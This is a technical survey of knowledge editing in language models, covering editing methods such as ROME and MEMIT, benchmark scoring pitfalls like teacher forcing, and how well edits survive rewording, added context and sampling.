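# How well edited facts hold up in language models under rewording, added context and contradiction

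## What a fact edit is and what an edited model is tested on

Knowledge editing changes one chosen fact in a trained language model and aims to leave everything else the model does unchanged. Researchers write the fact as a triple (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object, and an edit replaces the original object o with a new one, o*. In an example from *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025), s is Tim Cook, r is "works for", o is Apple and o* is Amazon. The edit prompt is the short text from which a method computes the change, in this case "Tim Cook works for".

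Some of a model's facts are wrong from the start, and more go out of date after its training data ends. Editing corrects such facts individually, because retraining a large model to change one person's employer makes no economic sense. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) needed about two seconds on one graphics processor to edit a fact in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Many experiments insert falsehoods instead of corrections, such as Cook's move to Amazon. This makes a cleaner test because the training data almost certainly never contained the falsehood, so an answer of "Amazon" can be attributed to the edit.

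### How a transformer recalls a fact

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Each layer adds two things to the vector at a position: the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the output of a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on that position alone. For layer l,

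h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h is the vector, a the attention output and m the MLP output. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and those probabilities determine the next word. Since layers only ever add, an edit that writes "Amazon" into the stream at an early layer does nothing by itself to stop a later layer from adding "Apple".

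A language model recalls a fact in roughly two steps. Early and middle layers first gather information about the subject at its last token ("Cook" in "Tim Cook"). Attention in later layers then moves the relevant part of that information to the final position, where the model produces its answer.

Meng and colleagues found the gathering point with a method they called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, then again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In further runs, they kept the noise but restored a single internal vector to its value from the run without noise. Restoring the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. At that token, restoring an MLP output recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring an attention output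 only 1.6.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J get from the subject's last token to the answer. By the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 words that scored highest under that token's vector came from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. Blocking the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

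The later attention layers do more than copy the subject's vector. In GPT-2, when the right answer ranked first in an attention layer's output, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector. So the vector at "Cook" holds many associations, and attention uses the relation "works for" to extract one of them.

To see which words a vector makes most likely, Geva and colleagues used the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. The researcher takes a vector from the middle of the network and applies the step that normally comes after the last layer, as if the computation had ended there. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2, the top words include "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". The result is an approximation, and a poor one in early layers, but the logit lens is still the most direct way to watch an edit fail. When Park and colleagues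 put a question about the iPhone before the edit prompt, it showed "Apple" emerging gradually at the later layers of a model edited to answer "Amazon".

The two-step account has exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", Meng and colleagues found that the decisive token was the first, "Windows". According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLPs do much of the recall in GPT-based models, while models built on the Qwen architecture hold facts more in attention. Geva and colleagues also point to a 2023 result by Hase and colleagues, who successfully changed facts by editing weights outside the places that tracing identifies, so where a model recalls a fact apparently does not determine where it can be edited.

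### The families of editor

The simplest editing method is fine-tuning. The researcher continues training the model on the edit prompt, with the new answer as the target, until the model assigns that answer a high probability. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J without limiting the weight changes, the new answer became more likely than the original on every edit prompt, but also on nearly 90% of prompts about other subjects whose answers should not have changed. Limiting how far each weight could move preserved the answers for most of those other subjects, but the edit then failed on about half of the rewordings.

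A learned update network is trained to transform the ordinary training update before it is applied to the model. The best-known is MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021). Ordinary fine-tuning computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust each weight. MEND passes that gradient through small auxiliary networks and applies the output instead. According to *PropMEND* (2025), MEND's designers train these networks beforehand on practice edits, each with a further input that the edit should affect and an unrelated one that it should not. The gradient for one example at one layer is the product of two vectors, so the auxiliary networks can process those vectors instead of the full matrix, which keeps the computation manageable. Training takes hours or days, after which each edit takes around a tenth of a second.

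Locate-then-edit methods use no practice edits and rely instead on the account of recall above. They treat the second weight matrix of an MLP as a lookup table that takes in a key (the vector that stands for the subject) and returns a value (the vector that holds what the layer has stored about it). The method reads the key at the last subject token, searches for a value that makes the model output "Amazon", and solves for the weight change that maps the key to that value while disturbing as little else as possible. ROME, by Meng and colleagues, does this for a single fact at a single layer, using a rank-one update. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads the change over several layers and handles thousands of facts at once. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter that removes the parts of the weight change that would noticeably alter the layer's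 output for 100,000 sampled Wikipedia facts. These edits work in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

In-context editing leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt. The simplest version places the fact before the question, as in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025). IKE, the best-known method, adds worked examples chosen for their similarity to the edit. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three kinds of example: "copy" examples give the new answer, "update" examples repeat it for a reworded prompt, and "retain" examples show a similar fact whose answer stays the same.

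External memories store edits outside the model and add a gate that decides when to use them. In SERAC, from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), the gate is a classifier trained on pairs of an edit and an input to judge whether the input falls within the edit's scope. If it does, a separate model trained to answer in line with a given edit responds; otherwise the original model does. GRACE, from *Aging with GRACE* (2022), puts its gate inside the network. It keeps a codebook of keys, values and distances, and when the vector entering a chosen layer is close enough to a stored key, the stored value replaces that layer's output. In both designs, a question that the gate misses gets the original answer because the original weights are unchanged.

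Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, observe that fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and MEMIT, which all change a model's weights, have the same main objective, which is to make the new answer as likely as possible given the edit prompt. The methods differ in how they turn that objective into new weights. A high score on the edit prompt therefore shows little more than that the optimisation worked.

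### Two datasets and three scores

Most of the numbers in this field come from two datasets, CounterFact and zsRE. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact's 21,919 records from false facts that a model gives low probability before the edit. One record changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. It contains the edit prompt ("The headquarters of Gazi University is in"), two paraphrases, ten prompts about other institutions that are in Ankara, and some openings for the model to continue freely, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by". zsRE began as a question-answering dataset and contains true facts. A typical record has the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", the answer 1958, a rephrased version of the question, and an unrelated question drawn at random.

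Both datasets yield the same three scores, though they compute them differently.

| Score | Example after the edit Apple → Amazon | Pass in CounterFact | Pass in zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "Tim Cook works for" | Amazon more probable than Apple | Amazon the most probable answer |
| Generalization | "Tim Cook is an employee of" | Amazon more probable than Apple | Amazon the most probable answer |
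| Specificity | CounterFact: "Craig Federighi works for"; zsRE: a question on some other topic | Apple more probable than Amazon | The dataset's answer still the most probable |

The CounterFact column is a weak test because it only checks whether the new answer is more probable than the old one and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose an edit changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, and after "Tim Cook works for" the edited model gives "the" a probability of 40%, "a" 20%, "Amazon" 3% and "Apple" 2%. The edit passes, but a user who lets the model write will hardly ever see the word "Amazon". Some records pass even without an edit. Fang and colleagues measured an efficacy of 7.85% and a generalization of 10.58% for the unedited Llama 3 (8 billion parameters).

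Meng and colleagues also reported the average margin between the two probabilities, which changes much more than the pass rate. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the pass rate falls from 100.0% on the edit prompt to 96.4% on paraphrases, while the margin falls from 97.9 percentage points to 62.7. Anyone reading only the pass rates would conclude that rewording has almost no effect. Fang and colleagues report only pass rates for these three scores in their main comparison.

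zsRE sets a higher bar, since the right answer has to beat every alternative. In practice, though, evaluators often supply the correct earlier tokens of a long answer while scoring the next one, a shortcut called teacher forcing, and this makes the bar easier to clear. Its specificity score has a worse problem. Because the unrelated questions come from anywhere, they seldom land near the damage: in the GPT-2 XL experiments of Meng and colleagues, every editor scored between 23.2% and 24.9%, against 24.2% for the unedited model. On CounterFact's neighbouring subjects, specificity for the same model ran from 5.5% to 75.4% depending on the editor.

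Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that many of those zsRE questions could not have measured preserved knowledge. They put 2,000 of them to an unedited Llama 3 and had another model judge the replies, only about 33% of which agreed with the dataset's answers. On the questions where its reply was inconsistent with the dataset, Llama 3 still scored 37.6% under teacher forcing, only slightly below the 40.6% on questions it had answered correctly. Much of that score probably comes from fluency, because once the test has supplied "Massachusetts", the model can predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Liu and colleagues prefer to compare the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, without using the dataset's answer, which seems the sounder definition of "unchanged".

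### Where else the fact turns up

Users of an edited model don't keep to the exact prompt used for the edit. The smallest change they make is rewording, as in "Which company pays Tim Cook's salary?", and even a method that puts the new fact in the prompt can fail on it. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a CounterFact case in which IKE's prompt produced the right answer to the original query and a wrong one to its paraphrase. Other text may also come before the question, and it may not mention Cook. Park and colleagues, for example, use "Who's in charge of developing the iPhone?" as a distracting opening. In a long conversation, the fact may come up several times, or only after many turns on other subjects. The user may contradict it ("Are you sure? I read that he works for Apple") or paste in an article that does. The model may also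 have to reason with the fact rather than state it. Zhang and colleagues describe a model edited to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft. It could easily name the founder but struggled to say which college Microsoft's founder had attended.

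## Rewording the question and letting the model answer freely

When someone asks an edited model about Tim Cook, the question rarely repeats the wording of the edit prompt, and the model has to write its own answer, whereas many tests only score a prepared one. Both differences from the standard test lower the scores. The second is easier to overlook because it concerns how evaluators compute a score rather than what they ask.

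### How teacher forcing passes a wrong answer

Because teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier tokens, the model's own first choice never enters the text. Suppose an edit moves Tim Cook to Amazon Web Services, and each of those three words is one token. The evaluator uses the rewording "Tim Cook is an employee of" and finds the following (invented) probabilities:

| Text the model sees | Its most probable next token | Correct token | Match |
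|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Apple (50%) | Amazon (40%) | No |
| The prompt + "Amazon" | Web (70%) | Web (70%) | Yes |
| The prompt + "Amazon Web" | Services (99%) | Services (99%) | Yes |

The usual token score is two out of three. A CounterFact-style comparison can give the edit an even higher score. Liu and colleagues describe a version that compares the average likelihood per token. Here the geometric average is about 65% for "Amazon Web Services" and 50% for "Apple", so the edit passes outright. But a model that decodes freely, always taking its most probable token, begins with "Apple" and never reaches the two easy tokens.

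Those tokens are easy to predict for the same reason as "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts", though the original fact can still make a different token more likely. *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the example of an edit that changes Lionel Messi's birthplace from Rosario, Argentina to Milan, Italy. The model's original knowledge makes "Argentina" more likely as the second word, but supplying "Milan" makes "Italy" more likely.

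If the correct token had ranked first at all three positions under teacher forcing, greedy decoding (taking the most probable token every time) would have written the same three tokens. A perfect token score therefore guarantees that greedy decoding gives the right answer, but doesn't guarantee that any text after the answer is correct.

### Where the scores go when the model writes for itself

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested editing as a way to correct a model's mistakes on ordinary questions. Their dataset, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering collections. One record pairs the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with the answer, Horacio Coppola, and a rewording by GPT-4, "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?". They kept only the questions each model had answered wrongly, more than 10,000 per model. In the main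 experiment, they made each edit on a fresh copy of the model.

Yang and colleagues split an evaluation into four parts: the input, how the model generates, where the output ends, and the scoring. Earlier evaluations gave the model only the question, used teacher forcing, compared exactly as many tokens as the correct answer has, and counted how many matched. Their test puts a short instruction before the question and lets the model decode greedily until it produces a full stop, a line break or an end marker. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then judges whether the whole answer is correct.

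On QAEdit, success on the edit question fell from 95.6% under the old test to 38.9% under the new one, averaged over six editors and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It also fell on the two older datasets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. Most of the drop therefore comes from the change of test, and little of it from QAEdit's harder questions.

To separate the four parts, Yang and colleagues ran controlled comparisons on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama 3. In the table below, each row adds one change to the row above it. FT-M is fine-tuning with the loss computed only on the answer tokens. WISE stores edits in a second memory and uses a router to choose between that memory and the original one.

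| Test on the edit question | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| + instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| + free decoding | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| + judge in place of token matches | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| + model stops by itself | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

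MEND's score on Llama 2 fell from 94.2% under the old test to 33.3% under the new one. MEND does not run on Llama 3.

Yang and colleagues attribute most of the inflation to teacher forcing and the fixed length together. The two are linked because teacher forcing also fixes the length, but the fixed length matters much more. Free decoding lowers ROME's score by 7.9 points, and letting the model decide when to stop lowers it by another 22.7. The difference is larger without the instruction. FT-M then still scores 100% under free decoding, as expected from the argument about greedy decoding, but drops to 20.2% when the model has to decide when to stop.

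The edited models continue after the answer in a few different ways. One repeats "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another gives the correct name, Mary Kom, then describes her boxing career, which is irrelevant to the question. A third contradicts itself, claiming that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. This is plausibly because the editing objective raises the probability of the answer's tokens but usually doesn't specify what should follow them.

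Some of these failures are worse for the edit than others. The judge is instructed to mark a repeated answer as incorrect, but a user who reads Röntgen's name four times has still received the new fact. So 38.9% understates how often edits hold, and 95.6% greatly overstates it. The judged scores at fixed length, 78.3% for ROME and 70.4% for MEMIT, are probably closer to the true rate, although they miss the answers that go wrong later.

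Rewording lowers scores further, by an amount that depends on the dataset. In the full experiment on Llama 3, under the new test, ROME fell from 69.1% on QAEdit's edit questions to 57.0% on the rewordings, and MEMIT from 64.9% to 56.6%, while FT-M lost nothing. On CounterFact, ROME fell from 87.7% to 49.1%. Surprisingly, ROME scored lower on the same paraphrases under the old test, at 42.2%. This is probably because CounterFact's paraphrases are openings of sentences, and the old test requires the new answer immediately, whereas a judge can accept a sentence that takes a few words to reach it.

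All these figures come from models with a single edit. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits in sequence to the same model, average success under the new test dropped to about 9%. FT-M held up best, at 40.5%.

### One greedy answer or many samples

Greedy decoding gives one answer per question. Chat services commonly sample instead, drawing each token at random according to its probability. A temperature setting controls how often unlikely tokens appear. No published study appears to have measured how temperature or repeated sampling affects how often a model reverts to the old fact after an ordinary fact edit.

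Sampling should matter little on the edit prompt itself. In an example from *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), a ROME edit gave the new answer, "Apple", a probability of 0.992 and left the original, "Microsoft", below 0.001. With those probabilities, 64 samples at temperature 1 would have less than about a 6% chance of including "Microsoft". Sampling can matter more on a reworded prompt. With the probabilities in the Amazon Web Services example, greedy decoding always begins with "Apple", but sampling at temperature 1 would begin 40% of the answers with "Amazon". A single greedy answer doesn't show how close the two probabilities are, whichever answer is ahead.

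The closest experiment on edited models is *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023). It used ROME to "delete" CounterFact facts from GPT-J by training the model towards an empty response, then tried to recover each original answer within a short list of candidates. One attack sampled outputs for paraphrased prompts, and two others used information from inside the network. With 20 candidates, the list included the original answer in up to 38% of cases. This is the best result across all three attacks, so it does not isolate the effect of sampling. The edits also targeted an empty response rather than a new fact.

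Work on unlearning, which trains models to forget certain texts, gives cleaner evidence about sampling. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured the expected worst leak among k sampled answers and found that it rose sharply with k for nearly every method. When asked for a new bus route number, one unlearned model produced gibberish under greedy decoding, but one of its 64 samples at the low temperature of 0.2 contained the right number, 669. Their explanation, which resembles the teacher-forcing example in reverse, is that once sampling happens to produce the first token of the forgotten answer, the rest follows with high confidence. Some correct answers may be guesses, though, since the retrained model used for comparison also produced 669 in one of its 64 samples, and the old route was number 666. Any test of reversion under sampling would need the same kind of control.

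### Changing the words of the question

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of wording in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*. They edited Llama 2 chat models with six methods, one fact at a time, and let the models generate their answers. Each test prompt contained a form of the question, either alone or with one of four kinds of context: the subject's Wikipedia profile with the original answer removed, the same profile preceded by an unrelated subject's profile, a dialogue based on the profile, or that dialogue with an unrelated conversation inserted.

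Besides the edit prompt and the benchmark's own paraphrases, Ma and colleagues used fill-in-the-blank sentences and prompts with a pronoun in place of the subject. To make the fill-in-the-blank sentences, they had another language model expand the edit prompt into a longer sentence that included the original answer, then cut the answer out. The blank can fall anywhere, even before the subject's name. They also wrote two prompts that cast doubt on the new answer, and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) reuses them.

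These are the results for ROME and MEMIT on 2,000 CounterFact records with the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Context | Question | ROME: new answer | ROME: reversion | MEMIT: new answer | MEMIT: reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Edit prompt | 99.9% | – | 99.9% | – |
| None | Benchmark paraphrase | 74.7% | 2.2% | 78.2% | 2.0% |
| None | Fill-in-the-blank | 66.7% | 8.1% | 73.4% | 5.5% |
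| Profile | Edit prompt | 55.7% | 26.3% | 81.2% | 14.5% |
| Profile | Fill-in-the-blank | 24.7% | 24.8% | 43.9% | 15.7% |
| Profile | Pronoun | 21.3% | 34.9% | 39.6% | 27.3% |

The new-answer score counts outputs whose first sentence contains the new answer. The reversion score counts outputs that contain the original answer, ignoring anything after "not" or "instead of", so "Amazon, not Apple" does not count as a return to Apple. Both scores use plain text searches, and an output such as "Apple, not Amazon" counts toward both.

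About a quarter of ROME's edits fail when the question is simply paraphrased, but the original answer appears in only 2.2% of outputs. The model usually gives neither the new answer nor the original one when an edit fails, so a failure under paraphrase is poor evidence that the original fact has come back. Reversion becomes common only when related text precedes the question. When the prompt also uses a pronoun, ROME's outputs contain the original answer more often than the new one.

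The unedited model gave the original answer on only 31.8% of CounterFact's edit prompts, and on 57.0% when worked examples showed it what kind of answer to give. The reversion rate of 34.9% is therefore about the same as the unedited model's rate on a bare prompt. The comparison is rough, since a passage about the subject can help the model recall the answer, but it means reversion scores have a ceiling well below 100%.

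Changing both the context and the question can lower scores by more than the sum of the separate effects. MEMIT's score drops by 18.7 points with the profile alone, 26.5 with the fill-in-the-blank form alone, and 56.0 with both. The blanks are probably not too awkward a task for a model this size, since IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, scores 97.8% on them without context. SERAC, whose classifier has to recognise the question first, scores 1.4%.

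The pronoun result would be expected for ROME and MEMIT, because they tie the edit to the last subject token. "He works for" contains no such token, so the model has to retrieve the new employer from an earlier mention of Cook. When Ma and colleagues restored the subject's name in such questions, ROME's score rose from 21.0% to 36.8% on 1,000 records. FT-M does not depend on that token in the same way, and it scored 85.7% with a profile and a pronoun. This contrast is only suggestive, because a fine-tuned model may also have learned to give the new answer too readily.

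Using a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, did not help. ROME scored 73.0% on the paraphrases and MEMIT 60.7%. The weakness also appeared when the edits were true. Ma and colleagues edited GPT-J, a model from 2021, with facts that had changed between 2021 and 2023. ROME and MEMIT both scored 100% on the edit prompts and 73.9% on paraphrases, but on the blanks ROME fell to 37.0% and MEMIT to 25.3%.

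### Well-known facts

CounterFact's subjects are mostly obscure, which may make editing look easier than it is. Ma and colleagues found that the entities in CounterFact and zsRE cluster around 100 to 1,000 monthly Wikipedia page views, while more of those in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two ordinary question-answering datasets, have 10,000 to 100,000. Many of the benchmark facts are also only weakly encoded in the model. In roughly 15% of CounterFact records, the unedited Llama 2 assigned the original answer no higher probability than its false replacement, so the edit did not have to overcome a preference for the original.

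Ma and colleagues then sorted the CounterFact edits by three measures of popularity: page views of the subject, the number of links it has in the Wikidata knowledge graph, and the number of two-step paths between the subject and the answer. As popularity rose, success declined only slightly on the edit prompt but much faster on paraphrases. For ROME, the gaps from the average were about 14 points by views, 21 by links and 9 by paths; for MEMIT, they were 11, 13 and 7. An edit to Tim Cook's employer, which people are more likely to ask about, should therefore be more fragile under rewording than an edit to the headquarters of Gazi University.

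There is only thin evidence for the obvious explanation, that models hold popular facts more firmly. Within most relations, popularity correlated only weakly (0.1 to 0.3) with whether the unedited model could recall the fact. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 31 billion parameters on false facts, then tested them on connected facts that they had known before. The models then made errors more often on facts whose answers many other facts share than on facts with rare answers. If models held popular facts more firmly, the opposite should have happened.

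The two findings are compatible because one concerns rewordings of the edited fact and the other concerns damage to neighbouring facts when the wording is unchanged. The studies also define popularity differently, by the subject in most of Ma and colleagues' measures and by the answer in the 2026 study. Both findings may arise because a popular fact has many connections, so a single update misses some ways of asking about it and also damages related facts. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

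A benchmark of harder cases could build on *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), which includes 1,000 edits to subjects chosen for their popularity, although its test questions mainly concern the consequences of an edit.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Evaluation practice has only partly changed since these studies. *MetaKE* (2026) still scores CounterFact paraphrases by whether the new answer is more probable than the original. *HoReN* (2026) uses free greedy decoding but fixes the output at the length of the correct answer, which leaves out the step that lowered scores most in Yang and colleagues' comparison. In 2025, Park and colleagues used a stricter rule for the edit prompt, requiring the first 50 generated tokens to include the new answer and not the original. They chose this rule because edited models sometimes begin with the new answer and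 then go back to the original.

The most direct recent comparison is by Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*. They edited Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) one fact at a time through a whole dataset, then scored the final model with teacher forcing and with free decoding. Their method, GLIME, trains on general preference data alongside each edit and rehearses earlier edits.

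| Dataset and editor | Edit prompt, teacher forcing | Edit prompt, free | Paraphrase, teacher forcing | Paraphrase, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, AlphaEdit | 88.2% | 53.8% | 82.0% | 45.1% |
| zsRE, GLIME | 91.5% | 67.0% | 89.1% | 59.8% |
| MQuAKE, AlphaEdit | 91.2% | 60.4% | 49.7% | 51.4% |
| MQuAKE, GLIME | 93.7% | 83.0% | 80.6% | 80.0% |

MQuAKE is a dataset for multi-step questions. Here the edits use sentence openings and the paraphrases are full questions, which is a larger change than most benchmarks make.

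Editors still score lower under free decoding than under teacher forcing. On the edit prompts, AlphaEdit scores more than 30 points lower on both datasets, and even GLIME scores 24.5 points lower on zsRE. Rewording seems to reduce scores less than it did in 2024. Under free decoding, AlphaEdit loses about 9 points between edit prompt and paraphrase, and GLIME loses 3 to 7, whereas ROME and MEMIT lost 25 and 22 in the experiments of Ma and colleagues. But AlphaEdit's scores on the edit prompt were already 60% or less after hundreds of edits, which left less room for a further drop. The two sets of results also use different paraphrases and editors.

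Yang and colleagues' single edits on Llama 3 are closer to the 2024 conditions, and ROME still lost 38.6 points on CounterFact when the questions were reworded. GLIME's figures suggest some progress on simple paraphrases, but no like-for-like comparison confirms it. For the harder combinations, such as a related passage followed by a question that refers to the subject only as "he", no study appears to have repeated the full 2024 grid on a newer model.

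## Why the weight update depends on the prompts used to compute it

We can derive mathematically why some rewordings defeat an edit. ROME computes its weight change from a few short texts that contain the subject's name. The change has its full effect on the average of the vectors the model computes for the subject in those texts, and a short formula gives its effect on any other vector.

### A ROME edit step by step

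Let W be the second weight matrix of the MLP that ROME edits. It turns a key k into the value Wk.

To find the key for Tim Cook, Meng and colleagues generate 50 random snippets of 2 to 10 tokens, place each before the name, and read the vector that enters W at "Cook". The vectors differ because earlier text affects how the model represents a name. ROME uses their average, k*, as the key.

ROME next finds a value, v*, without yet changing any weights. It treats the layer's output at "Cook" as a free vector and adjusts it by gradient descent until "Amazon" becomes likely after "Tim Cook works for", again with snippets in front. A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions after "Tim Cook is a" close to what they were, so that the model's other information about Cook changes little.

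Finally, ROME solves for a new matrix W′ that maps k* to v* and otherwise changes the layer's outputs as little as possible. Write Δ for W′ − W. The average of ‖Δk‖² over ordinary keys measures the disturbance, and it depends on those keys only through C, the average of kkᵀ, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. (C is a covariance matrix, except that nobody subtracts the mean first.) Minimising the disturbance subject to Δk* = v* − Wk* is a standard Lagrange-multiplier problem. Its solution has the form Δ = u(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ for some vector u, and the constraint then determines u:

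W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The change is called rank-one because it is a column vector times a row vector. For any key, the edit can only add a multiple of v* − Wk*, the difference between the new value and the old one.

MEMIT relaxes the exact constraint by minimising the sum of squared errors on the edited facts and on ordinary keys, so it can fit thousands of edits approximately at once. According to *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), the ordinary keys get a weight of 15,000 in this sum.

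MEMIT also computes its target vector at the last of several layers and spreads the weight update over all of them, as *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* describes. With five layers, the update to the lowest is meant to close a fifth of the gap between the current vector and the target. The next is meant to close a quarter of what remains, then a third, a half, and all of the rest. MEMIT updates the layers from the bottom up because each change alters the inputs to the layers above. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the direction of the intended change to the vector depends on the fact and the language, while the layer affects only its size.

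### The share of the edit that another prompt receives

Multiplying W′ by some other key k gives

W′k = Wk + g(k)(v* − Wk*), where g(k) = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

So g(k) is the share of the edit that a prompt with key k receives, and it equals 1 for k*. When MEMIT edits a single fact, the change that key k receives in each layer is likewise g(k) times the change that k* receives.

An example with two-dimensional keys shows how this can go wrong. Let C = diag(4, 1), so ordinary keys vary more in their first coordinate than in their second. Let k* = (2, 1). Then C⁻¹k* = (0.5, 1), and the denominator is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. Suppose a prompt about "Timothy Cook" has the key (2, 0.4) and a prompt about another Apple executive has the key (3, 0). Their shares are (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.70 and 1.5/2 = 0.75.

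| Key | Prompt | Cosine similarity to k* | Share of the edit | Share if the identity matrix replaces C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | Average of the editing texts | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (2, 0.4) | Cook, reworded | 0.965 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| (3, 0) | Another executive | 0.894 | 0.75 | 1.20 |

The reworded prompt's key points in nearly the same direction as k* but receives only 70% of the edit. C⁻¹ gives most weight to the coordinate in which ordinary keys seldom vary, because a change there disturbs little else, and the reworded key differs from k* in that coordinate. The other executive's prompt receives a larger share of the edit than the reworded prompt about Cook. If the model needs a share of 0.65 to answer "Amazon", it gives that answer for both men, but if it needs 0.72, it does so only for the other executive, whom the edit was not meant to affect.

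A larger v* doesn't solve this. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, derived two limits on the similarity kᵀC⁻¹k*, which is g(k) without its denominator. They assumed that a single attention layer connects the edited MLP to the output. Every key that stands for the subject then needs a similarity of at least

β_min = (ε₁ + ε₂) / (‖(w_new − w_old)ᵀW_V‖ · ‖v*‖)

Here ε₁ is the original answer's lead before the edit, ε₂ is the lead the new answer should have afterwards, w_new and w_old are the output vectors of the two answers, and W_V is the attention matrix that carries the value forward. Keys of unrelated subjects must stay below a maximum, β_max, which also has ‖v*‖ in its denominator. Doubling v* therefore halves both limits, so the edit affects more rewordings of the subject's name but also more of the subject's neighbours.

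### Which words can change the key

In these models, attention at each token can only use that token and earlier ones. "Tim Cook works for" and "Tim Cook is an employee of" therefore produce identical vectors at "Cook" in every layer, and the edit changes those vectors in the same way. If the edit works for one prompt and fails for the other, the failure must arise in later layers, where attention at the final position extracts the answer. ROME chose v* to produce "Amazon" after "works for", and attention may extract something else from the same vector when the wording is different.

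*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that after MEMIT edited layers 4 to 8 of a model, most of the increase in the new answer's score came from attention in later layers, 17 to 22. The MLPs in the edited layers added little to the score directly. ROME edits showed a similar pattern.

Text before the subject, by contrast, can shift the key. Much ordinary rewording adds such text. "Which company does Tim Cook work for?" puts half of the relation before the name, and an instruction placed before the question can also shift the key. CounterFact's paraphrases mix the two effects too, because they deliberately begin with unrelated text, as Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) note in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* A low paraphrase score therefore doesn't show whether the key shifted or the later layers failed. A cleaner test would vary only the words after "Cook".

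ROME and MEMIT allow for such shifts by averaging over snippets, but the average can only represent the kinds of text in those snippets. Park and colleagues point out that MEMIT's snippets start with common words such as "The", "Because" or "You" and have little influence on the fact. They also found that the value vectors a model produces in different contexts were further apart after a MEMIT edit than before it. The formula for g(k) probably explains this. If one context receives 0.9 of the edit and another receives 0.5, the edit adds a difference of 0.4(v* − Wk*) between their value vectors.

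### How far keys drift and which subjects overlap

Yan and colleagues measured the drift in Llama 2, using keys from layer 5 for 100 CounterFact facts. They altered the input in one of three ways: replacing the subject's name with one of ten alternatives from GPT-4o-mini (such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia"), attaching 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text, or shuffling the tokens of the subject's name. They divided each similarity by the subject's similarity to itself to get g(k). The success rates below come from a separate set of 400 facts and measure how often the new answer was the most probable one.

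| Input | Share of the edit | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | 1.0 | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Unrelated long text added | 0.2 to 0.9 | 89.8% | 92.3% |
| Another name for the subject | Generally below 0.4 | 61.0% | 73.3% |
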